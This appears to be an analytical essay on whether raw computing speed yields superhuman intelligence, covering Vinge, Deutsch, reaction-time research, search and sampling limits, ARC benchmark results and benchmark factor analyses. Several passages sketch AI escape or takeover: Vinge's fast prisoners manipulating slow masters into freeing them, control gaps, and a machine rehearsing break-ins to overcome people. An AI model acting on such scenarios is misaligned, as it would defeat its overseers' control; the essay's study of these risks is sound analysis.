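Vinge calls a mind that is human in everything but speed *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* would be more than this, though he admits it is hard to say precisely what. To show the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would presumably gain a lot of experience but no human insight. Vinge adds that the outcome might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

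The example is a convincing argument against the claim that enough speed makes any mind smarter. If a mind can't take some step at all, running it faster only makes it fail sooner. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) argued similarly that, because enough parallel hardware can always increase a program's raw speed, it is hard to connect speed itself with any advance in the program's intelligence. "Always" is too strong, because some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

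Vinge thinks even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asks readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that over a few years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Three of those years would be about a minute and a half for the masters.

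This is plausible about planning, but it leaves out feedback. A master who takes ten seconds to reply keeps the prisoner waiting nearly four months, so in three years the prisoner gets about nine replies. The prisoner can study each reply at length, but can learn how the masters react only as fast as they reply. The masters, in turn, may not be able to stop something that acts before they notice it. Sandberg calls such mismatches between the speed of computation and the speed of control "cybernetic gaps", and he expects faster computing to widen them. He also expects slow physical machinery to limit how quickly a fast mind can act on the world.

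Elsewhere in his essay, Vinge treats speed as more important. Animals can adapt and invent, he writes, but often no faster than natural selection. People run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expects machines that run such simulations faster still to bring a change as radical as the one from animals to people. But people's speed advantage over natural selection came from a new method, trying out actions in their heads without performing them, rather than from doing the same thing faster.

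A better method can easily beat faster hardware. Suppose two people are looking for a name in an alphabetical directory of a million names. One reads from the beginning and checks 500,000 names on average. The other opens the directory in the middle, rules out the half that can't contain the name, and repeats this with what is left, which takes about 20 checks. Even if the first person became a thousand times faster, they would still take longer on average. Someone who only timed the two searches would conclude that the second person checked names faster, when the advantage comes entirely from the method.

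A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* suggests a way to tell gains in speed from improvements in method. Greater speed smoothly reduces the time a system needs for every task, while better methods can suddenly reduce the time for certain tasks.

### Deutsch's case that no mind is superior in kind

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that people already have what the dog lacks. He set out his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, and in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* collects passages from the book, followed by readers' objections. His argument runs roughly as follows:

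1. A brain is a universal computer, which means that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Its hardware can therefore fall short of another mind's only in speed and memory. If some part of the brain specialises in love or mathematics, it still works by passing signals, and a device that computed the same signals could replace it.
3. People can add speed and memory. They have long done so with pencil and paper, and if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
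4. People are also *universal explainers*, which means that they can understand anything that has an explanation.
5. So an AI with general intelligence might be faster than people or remember more, but it could not understand anything that must remain beyond them.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people only lack speed or memory, computers can supply more. If they lack something no machine could supply, Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, and Deutsch regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural.

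Deutsch and Vinge agree that thinking faster would not make a dog as smart as a person. Deutsch told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush has no program for getting out except to shake itself, because it has no concept of making things worse for a while to escape. Thinking faster would not give it that concept. Deutsch guesses that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody transferred the program into its brain, which would take intricate changes to its neurons, much like the rewiring Vinge imagines for a dog. The two disagree about whether any mind could be as far beyond human minds as human minds are beyond a dog's.

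Patel tests the argument on people by citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, nothing in their hardware prevents it. They would have to learn a great deal first, including habits of thought from a different culture, and they might not want to. Patel objects that identical twins who grow up in different families still get similar IQ scores, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch answers that the twins may share some unmeasured trait that affects how adults treat them. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it, and he concedes that no experiment could refute his wider claim that all interesting problems are soluble.

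The fourth step is the weakest because it doesn't follow from the first. A person could carry out by hand every instruction of a program that converses in Mandarin and still not understand a word of the conversation. Deutsch distinguishes running a program from understanding, so he needs a separate argument that people can understand everything. His reply to Rees isn't enough, because Rees could accept that everything has an explanation and still think that some explanations are too large for a human brain to hold. One reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes this objection, arguing that limits on memory restrict which concepts a mind can entertain, so a limit of quantity becomes a limit of quality. Another grants that a person whose brain hardware improved bit by bit might come to understand anything, but that person still couldn't explain it all to their earlier self.

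### What a person could do in one lifetime

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people may think too slowly for the principle to matter in practice. He accepts that people could not solve many *travelling salesman problems*, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. Ordinary calculation can be out of reach too. A person doing one step of arithmetic every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a chip that does a quadrillion operations a second.

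*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) accordingly claims that people can't emulate some computer algorithms, while computers can run any algorithm that a person uses. This contradicts Deutsch's first step if it means that people couldn't emulate those algorithms even with unlimited time and memory, but it is plainly right about what people will ever do in practice.

People also have to find the right program before they can run it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter imagines giving a monkey an absurdly fast computer. The monkey may know it wants unlimited bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them. The commenter expects to do better than the monkey, but not well enough to come up with a really good strategy for changing the world.

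Deutsch can answer that people will use machines to make up the difference. Genewein and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, which makes the comparison pointless. They therefore limit the help people may have, and require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They also consider a higher standard, under which a system is superintelligent if it does no better with help from a large group of people than it does alone, so someone who keeps up by consulting it contributes nothing to the answer.

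That matters a great deal for dominance, because people can borrow a machine's speed only while they control the machine or whoever controls it cooperates. If their opponent is the machine, they need other machines that are capable enough to oppose it and that keep working for them. Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee that such machines would exist or that they would keep working for people.

One can go further than Deutsch and object to the word "superintelligence". People who describe such a system usually mention faster processing, a larger memory and instant sharing of knowledge between copies. These are all better equipment for familiar kinds of thinking, so perhaps only the equipment is "super". This objection is a fair reply to anyone who infers from fast circuits alone that a machine will have thoughts nobody could follow. But it isn't very reassuring, because a system with ordinary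 bad judgement could do enormous damage if it ran a power grid and acted faster than anyone could intervene.

A chess program can win with a move that no grandmaster can explain. This counts against a stronger version of the objection, which is that an answer isn't intelligent if nobody could ever explain it to people, however long they had.

### Reaction times and test scores

Psychologists have long studied whether people with quicker reactions do better on intelligence tests. In the simplest experiment, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on. In a *choice* task, there are several lights, each with its own button. Researchers then calculate the correlation between reaction times and test scores. The correlation would be 0 if the two were unrelated and −1 if shorter times went perfectly with higher scores.

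*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The correlation between measured intelligence and reaction time was about −0.22 for simple reactions and about −0.40 when people had eight choices. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, about 5% and 16%.

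Such averages probably understate the link, because many of the studies tested students. Students tend to have high, similar scores, which makes any correlation with scores look weaker, according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. In a representative sample of 55-year-olds, the correlation between scores and four-choice reaction time was −0.49, which means reaction time accounted for about 24% of the variation in scores.

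Larson (1989) argued that general ability has very little to do with "generic" speed and is mainly related to how efficiently people process information when a task demands more of it. In a study he cited, the gap between higher-ability and lower-ability groups grew with the complexity of the task, with a correlation of 0.94. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) describe a rival explanation, that people differ in intelligence because some are better at keeping their attention on a task. Someone whose attention wanders will also press the button late, so slow reactions could be a symptom of poor attention rather than the cause of a low score.

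These studies are weak evidence about machines. The quickest and slowest healthy adults differ far less in speed than a person and a computer do, and a pattern within the human range may not continue outside it. The studies also compare different people, whose brains differ in many ways besides speed. Nobody has made one person's brain a thousand times faster and tested it again, but engineers can do almost exactly that with a computer. If they run the same program on a faster chip, and the program doesn't depend on timing, it gives the same answers sooner. This is true however strongly speed and intelligence are correlated among people, and the extra speed is useful even if they aren't correlated at all.

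### A test for telling speed from quality

A machine's advantage is speed if an ordinary person with unlimited time would reach the same answer, and quality if the person would not. This test assumes that the person has the same information as the machine, has pencil and paper, never tires or ages, and must find the method without help.

A calculator's advantage over a person at multiplication is clearly speed. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding up, which a person could finish in a few days.

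The test has to require that the person reach the answer by working toward it, not by trying everything. With unlimited time, a person could write out every possible string of symbols and eventually produce a correct proof of any provable theorem. If that were allowed, nearly every advantage in mathematics would count as one of speed.

In harder cases, people disagree about whether more time would be enough. Deutsch would expect an ordinary person to arrive at quantum theory eventually, but Patel would not. Nobody can give a person unlimited time, but researchers can give people an hour, a day and a month on the same kind of problem and see whether they keep improving. If their results level off well below the machine's, they are probably not held back by a lack of time.

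Even if a machine's only advantage is speed, that may still put people at a serious disadvantage in a contest with a deadline. If a machine finds a flaw in a bank's software in a minute, and the bank's engineers would have taken a year to find it, the machine has a year in which to use the flaw.

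## What can more computation buy, and what can it not?

A machine that matches people's answers in less time can use the time it saves to look for better ones, so a speed advantage may turn into a quality advantage. How much better the answers get depends on the problem. Running a million times faster makes a chess program much stronger, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a coin is fair.

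### Looking further ahead in chess

A chess program chooses a move by examining its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, but a good program can dismiss most of them. If six remain at each turn, the program must examine 6 positions to look one half-move (one player's move) ahead, 36 to look two ahead, and about 60 million to look ten ahead.

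Every further half-move multiplies the work by six, so the number of half-moves that a millionfold speed-up adds is the number of times one can multiply by six before reaching a million:

$$\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 6} \approx 7.7$$

With a million times as much computation, a program that used to look 10 half-moves ahead can look between 17 and 18 ahead in the same time. That is a large advantage in a game where a trap may take a dozen half-moves to close, but the program is still looking less than twice as far ahead.

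Better judgement could do almost as much without any extra speed. If the program considered only three moves in each position instead of six, it could look about 16 half-moves ahead by examining 60 million positions. It would have to choose those three moves well, because a program that rules out the winning move at the start won't find it by searching further ahead.

### Waiting for the coin to land

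Someone who wants to know how often a coin lands heads can flip it many times and take the proportion of heads as an estimate. The usual measure of how far such an estimate is likely to be off is its *standard error*:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the true chance of heads and $n$ is the number of flips. For a roughly fair coin, 100 flips give a standard error of about 0.05. An observer who sees 55 heads in 100 flips therefore can't tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one that had a lucky run. Cutting the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 flips, a hundred times as many.

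A faster processor would calculate the proportion of heads sooner, but the estimate would be no more accurate. At one flip every five seconds, 10,000 flips take about 14 hours, however fast the processor is. A more intelligent observer couldn't learn more from the same flips either, because if the flips are independent, the number of heads contains all the information they provide about the coin.

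An intelligent observer might find a better source of data, for example by examining how the coin's weight is distributed. Speed also helps when the data exist but nobody has had time to read them, as with a million old medical records. Once a machine has learned all it can from the records, it has to wait for new observations, as people do. The same formula applies to opinion polls. If voters are about evenly split on a proposal, a poll of 100 randomly chosen voters estimates the share who would accept it with a standard error of about 0.05, whether a machine or a human runs the poll.

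### Problems that outgrow any speed-up

Suppose someone has a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and wants to pack the most valuable selection that a bag can hold. The simplest method is to try every selection, and each extra item doubles the number of selections. A computer that checks a billion of them a second would need about 37 years for 60 items. A computer a million times faster would need about 20 minutes for 60 items, but about 37 years for 80. Cleverer methods often do much better, but nobody knows one that avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case.

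Computer scientists call this problem *NP-complete*, along with the travelling salesman problem and many others. Roughly, this means that people can check an answer efficiently but know no efficient way to find one. The venture capital firm Pebblebed, in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that such problems give a firmer idea of what AI can't do than talk about intelligence does. The theory classifies the problems themselves, so its limits apply to every method, however clever its inventor. Nobody has proved that an efficient method is impossible, but nearly all experts believe it is, and Pebblebed points out that finding one would break all existing practical cryptography. It concludes that hard problems will constrain AI systems much as they constrain people, and that people could use them to build further barriers.

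This is a good objection to the claim that enough intelligence can solve anything, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the limits concern exact answers in the worst case. For the bag, known methods guarantee a selection worth at least 99% of the best one, and the time they take grows far more slowly than the number of possible selections. A delivery company can likewise accept a route 1% longer than the shortest.

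Encryption is a better case for Pebblebed, because an almost correct key won't decrypt the message, and designers of encryption deliberately choose hard cases. Even so, an attacker who can't calculate a key may be able to trick someone into handing it over. Hard problems are also just as hard for people, so a machine competing with people needs better answers than theirs, but not perfect ones.

### Many attempts and a way to choose

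Finding a selection worth at least $1,000 may be hard, but checking one takes only addition. When checking is much easier than finding, a fast machine can produce many candidates and keep one that passes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is right is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500.

With enough attempts, a system that nearly always fails on its first try can nearly always succeed, even though each attempt is no better than before. A person using the same method by hand might need several lifetimes. In principle the machine is only faster, but because it reaches good answers that the person never would, its advantage in practice is one of quality.

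All of this depends on being able to check the answers. If nobody can tell which of the 500 attempts is right and the machine picks one at random, its chance of success is still 1%. It could choose the most common answer instead, which works if the right answer is the most common. But suppose the machine gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among thousands of attempts would then almost always be wrong, so the extra computation would make the result worse than a single attempt.

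A check that is only fairly reliable also limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the check passes every right answer along with one wrong answer in 100. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones pass. About 9% of the answers that pass are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that percentage.

Real attempts are not independent either, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model never comes up with the necessary idea, its chance of success is zero however often it tries. Vinge made a similar point when he doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would give it human insight.

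Thinking for longer helps more when the system can check its work. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never detects its errors, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it can test intermediate results, it can fix a bad step before building on it.

Companies now sell these uses of computation as settings. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has a "max" setting that gives the model more time to reason, run checks and revise its approach. Its "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default, as Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*. The previous model, GPT-5.5, has a Fast mode that produces text 1.5 times faster at 2.5 times the price, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model, but it runs several lines of reasoning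 in parallel and is meant to give better answers.

### Training against search in Hex

A system can also use computation earlier, during training, and researchers have measured how far computation at one stage can replace computation at the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The models used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program plays perfectly at those sizes, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play.

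Over most of the range between random and perfect play, a model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. Jones notes that having twice the compute gives the same odds in a very simple contest, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. The similarity may be a coincidence, as Jones says, but it would make sense if more compute gave a player a larger pool of strategies to choose from.

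Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones did not test boards larger than 9×9, but if the pattern continued, a million times the compute needed for 9×9 would be enough for perfect play on a board of about 16×16. That gain of seven steps is close to the 7.7 half-moves gained in the chess example, because in both cases each step multiplies the compute needed.

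Jones then varied how many positions trained models examined before each move, from 1 to 512. Examining more positions made the models substantially stronger, but each model's gains eventually levelled off. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a model could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search.

Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His eventual explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. A heavily trained model can therefore find, without searching, a move that a less trained model finds only by searching. In Hex, at least, part of what looks like better judgement is computation done during training.

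Hex suits this kind of exchange unusually well, because a program can work out exactly what any move would do, and every game has a definite winner. But once both sides play perfectly, more compute can't improve their play.

### What extra effort buys on ARC

Chollet's ARC puzzles are a better test of unfamiliar problems. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, and ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder. The organisation that runs the tests publishes costs alongside scores, so the results show how much scores have improved with extra *inference compute*, the computation a trained system uses while working on an answer.

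At first, using more computation improved results but was very expensive. In late 2024, OpenAI privately tested a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports scores of 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Spending a hundred times as much cut the failure rate from 24% to 12%.

Better models soon made much of that spending unnecessary. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.51 per task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. o3-preview's cheaper result was about ten points higher but cost roughly 400 times as much. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 cost $0.73 per task and scored only 9.9%.

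Developers also improved models' results by making them check and revise their work. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this *refinement loop* the defining theme of that year's competition. For each puzzle separately, a system proposes a program, tests it, uses the result to improve it, and repeats. Testing against the puzzle's example pairs rules out any program that fails to reproduce them, though a program that passes may still have the wrong rule.

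Knoop (2025) reported in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* that the winning competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. The best single commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20, and the best refinement system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30. Each step up cost 11 to 14 times as much and scored about 15 percentage points higher. Because these are different systems, the extra spending explains only part of the improvement.

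To isolate the effect of effort, one has to hold the model fixed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for a 2026 model on ARC-AGI-2:

| Effort setting of Opus 4.8 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Raising effort from low to medium added more than nine points and cost 71 cents more per task. The next 35 cents added less than half a point, which could easily be chance. Even at low effort, the model scored above the 54% that the best refinement system had reached in 2025, and it cost about one-eighteenth as much. This resembles Jones's result, with improvements in the model replacing search, although falling prices may also account for some of the savings.

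Opus 4.8's score levelled off while many solvable puzzles remained unsolved. ARC Prize's *Results* lists another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, at 89.2% on the same test in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Extra effort apparently did not give Opus 4.8 whatever enabled those models to solve more puzzles. A higher setting might have helped, but technical timeouts prevented ARC Prize from completing that run.

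Flat results mean less on ARC-AGI-1, because the best models already score close to the maximum. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5%, which suggests that the last few puzzles are faulty or ambiguous, or that current models fail them for some common reason.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows both patterns. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum. The page also gives results for each public puzzle. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, maximum effort solved eight that high effort missed, but missed three that high effort solved. On the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the only difference was one puzzle that only high effort solved. More thinking helped on average, but some of the variation between settings looks like luck.

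Scores on these tests typically level off as systems think for longer, a pattern that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as "asymptotic behavior as thinking time increases". How a system uses its computation can matter more than how much it uses. OpenAI reports in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that GPT-5.6 roughly tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer interactive test, with about a sixth of the output once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

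### When nobody can check the answer

Every score in the previous section comes from a test with an answer key. Scoring requires an agreed way to mark answers, so scores can't directly show how much extra computation helps on questions that nobody knows how to settle. The reasoning about votes and unreliable checks suggests that it helps much less on such questions.

Tests also differ in how well a system can check its answers while it works. An ARC puzzle comes with examples to test a rule against, but a legal brief or a marketing plan usually doesn't. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks from 55 fields, OpenAI reports a score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, 13.1 points more than Claude Fable 5. At medium effort it led by 11.4 points, so going beyond medium effort added only 1.7 points, even though the model was still far from full marks. This fits the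 idea that extra effort helps less when answers are hard to check, but the evidence is thin, because the figures are OpenAI's own and the model may have lacked knowledge or tools rather than ways to check its work.

A system with no outside check has to judge its own answers, and current systems don't always do this well. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that GPT-5.5 had difficulty telling what it knew from what it didn't. Later models may do better, but a model that is confident in a false belief can reason from it for an hour without becoming less confident.

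Refinement loops have the same difficulty outside puzzles. The company Poetiq reported 75% on ARC-AGI-2 for a system built on GPT-5.2, against 60% for the average human test-taker. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* mentions an observer's objection that the approach is specific to ARC and may not transfer to other problems. The objection is reasonable because a loop can improve an answer only if there is a way to check which version is better. In ARC, the example pairs provide that check. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has no such examples and may not learn for years whether it chose well.

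### Which problems reward speed

More speed leads to better answers when a system can produce a good answer at least occasionally and can recognise it before it has to act. Mathematics is a clear case when a program can check every step of a proof. So is the search for software flaws, because an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the software. Speed helps less with finding exact solutions to NP-complete problems. The machine can check what it finds, but in the worst case a large gain in speed lets it solve only slightly larger problems. Speed can still help a good deal if an approximate answer is enough.

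Faster computation does little to improve an answer when the missing information has to come from the outside world. A faster machine can't learn what a drug does to patients over five years in less than five years, unless it finds an earlier sign that predicts the result. It can help find better candidate drugs before the trial, but the trial itself may take just as long.

A machine trying to overcome people would face both kinds of problem. It could rehearse a break-in on copied software thousands of times an hour. It could simulate people's responses to the break-in just as often, but the simulations would only show what followed from its assumptions about people. Like Vinge's prisoners, the machine might have to wait for people's real responses to find out whether those assumptions were right.

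## Does superhuman skill in one domain carry over to others?

Finding flaws in software and predicting how people will react to a break-in are different skills. A machine that was superhuman at the first would be much more dangerous if that also made it good at the second. Researchers call this effect of skill in one domain on skill in another *transfer*. Learning algebra makes physics easier for people, for example, but Deep Blue's mastery of chess didn't help it do anything else. How much transfer to expect from an AI system depends partly on whether intelligence is one ability or many, and experts disagree about that.

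### The case against one ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the *linear model*, which places every mind on a single line from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They think of intelligence as a very large number of abilities that different minds can combine differently. People pick up languages easily but find abstract logic hard. Working out where things are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it may have little in common with solving word puzzles.

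A ranking on a single scale depends on how much weight each ability gets, and changing the weights can reverse it, as it did for the chess specialist and the beginner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of combining scores has an about equally plausible alternative that gives a very different result.

This argument applies only when the person and the machine are each better at something. A machine that beat a person on every test would score higher overall however the tests were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore need to show that AI will have an uneven profile, with superhuman and subhuman abilities in the same system. They expect this because AI systems have a different architecture from the brain and did not evolve under the same pressures. They call the result "strange intelligence", and predict that people will keep an advantage in some areas for as long as the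 architectures differ.

Their reasons don't fully support that prediction. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a machine to be much better at some things than at others, but even its weakest ability could be better than a person's. Whether people keep an advantage anywhere depends on how fast the machine's weak abilities improve.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term *savant system* for an AI with at least one ability well above the normal human level and others below it. Her examples are chatbots, including some from about 2023, that far exceeded people in some ways but struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people object to the idea of a "savant" because of the stereotypes attached to it. Schneider warns that AI may become superintelligent without ever going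 through a humanlike stage, and that people who expect one may be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn AI sceptics not to treat one bizarre mistake as proof that a system lacks general ability. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, although some critics had concluded from such mistakes that the programs understand nothing. Humans have blind spots too, and people don't treat optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

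One brilliant result doesn't prove that an AI system has broad ability. A high IQ score may indicate a person's other abilities, because people's abilities tend to go together. A machine's abilities might not, so the same score could tell us much less about what else it can do. Researchers can check whether AI abilities go together by looking at how AI systems do on many different tests.

### Scores that rise together

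AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each of a set of benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

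Statisticians summarise such patterns by extracting a common factor. One method is to rescale the scores so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives $k$ benchmarks a total variance of $k$. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures as much of that variance as possible. This sum is the *first principal component*. In the simplest case, where every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the weights are all equal and the component captures this share of the variance:

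$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If 12 benchmarks are unrelated, a single number can capture only one-twelfth, or about 8%, of the differences between models' scores. If the correlation between every pair of benchmarks is 0.79, it can capture about 81%.

Real data look much like this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variance. To check that a component is more than chance, researchers run the same analysis on random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks. Zhu's first component was more than five times as large as random scores would be likely to produce, while the second was too small to pass this test.

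Factor analysis is a related method that separates what benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 language models and 10 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In tests on people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

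In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao, Conway and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one in a sample of 29 models, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Krakauer reports that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models from late 2024 and 2025, after companies began to train models specially for reasoning. That would fit growing specialisation, but the second group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

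These correlations are a serious problem for part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case. They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated, but on these benchmarks the correlations are strong. Zhu found that a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its scores on tests of paid professional work and similar tasks. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, so the benchmarks measure more than one thing, but the extra factors explain little more of the variation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that benchmarks cover a small part of what minds do and mostly leave out abilities such as gripping objects with five fingers.

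### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Epoch AI uses the common factor to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one capability number. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which says how sharply scores rise as capability increases. An S-shaped curve connects these to the expected score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

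Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores it has. It then sets the scale so that the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

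The index compares models on whatever the benchmarks have in common. Epoch says a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain. Legg and Hutter's measure treats a chess computer the same way. A model with the mathematics scores expected at a general ECI of 160 might have an overall ECI of 155 if it does less well in other areas.

### Correlation without transfer

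Suppose a company trains its models in mathematics and law, using separate teams and separate data, and gives both teams more money each year. Over three years, the models' scores rise from 20 to 40 to 60 in mathematics and from 30 to 50 to 70 in law. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated across the three models, even though the mathematics team's work did not make any model better at law.

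Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want many abilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. The history of AI has examples of each pattern. AlphaGo mastered Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

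There are good reasons not to treat AI models like people in a psychology study. Krakauer notes that models are not independent of one another, because developers design each one to improve on its predecessors. The models also train on overlapping collections of internet text, and companies optimise them for known benchmarks. Comparing an early model that is bad at everything with a later one that is good at everything is enough to produce a strong correlation between scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

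Zhu tried to remove this effect. For each benchmark, he estimated how much of a model's score its release date predicted, subtracted that part, and ran the factor analysis on what was left. The first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to show how large the real fall was, or whether there was one. Release dates account for about half of the variation in models' scores on the factor, but one factor still dominated after the adjustment. This doesn't prove transfer either, because a company that outspends its rivals on every skill will also score higher on every benchmark than rivals' models released in the same month.

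After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a hint of specialisation in a second, much weaker component, which was only borderline significant. It separated models that were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

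An experiment would be more convincing than any of these correlations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics alone, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on law. The difference between their scores would measure how much the mathematics training carried over to law.

The answer affects how dangerous AI development is. In a deep world, a company that trained a model to write better software would also make it better at strategy and lying, whether or not the company wanted that. In a contingent world, somebody would have to pay to train each of those skills. Few people have reason to teach a machine how to overcome humanity, though an army or a criminal group might pay for some of the skills involved.

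### Ten abilities and a gap

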